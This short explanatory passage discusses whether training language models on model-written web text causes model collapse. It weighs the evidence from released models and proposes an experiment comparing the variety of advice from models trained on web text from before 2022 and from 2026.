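Released models have not shown the general loss of ability that people usually mean by model collapse. They kept improving while the model-written share of the web rose from almost nothing to perhaps a quarter and developers deliberately added large amounts of synthetic text to their training data. This is strong evidence that training on model output does not inevitably ruin a model.

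It is weaker evidence about what would happen without precautions. Developers filter their data, use tests and outside judges, and can keep all their earlier human text, so their training is closer to an accumulation loop than to a replacement loop. Models have also improved because of more computing power and better training methods, which could hide any harm from synthetic text. To measure that harm, a developer would need to compare the model with a second one that differed only in its training text.

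Progress on coding and reasoning is also weak evidence about the variety of a model's answers or about its values. A model could solve harder problems every year while its advice about family quarrels became more uniform.

Researchers could investigate this by training one small model on web pages archived before 2022 and another on the same amount of text from 2026, matched for language, subject and type of site. After fine-tuning both in the same way, they could ask each for advice on 500 personal problems, 20 times per problem, and have people count the distinct suggestions. If the second model offered fewer, that would suggest that newer web text narrows the advice a model gives, even if both models did equally well at mathematics.
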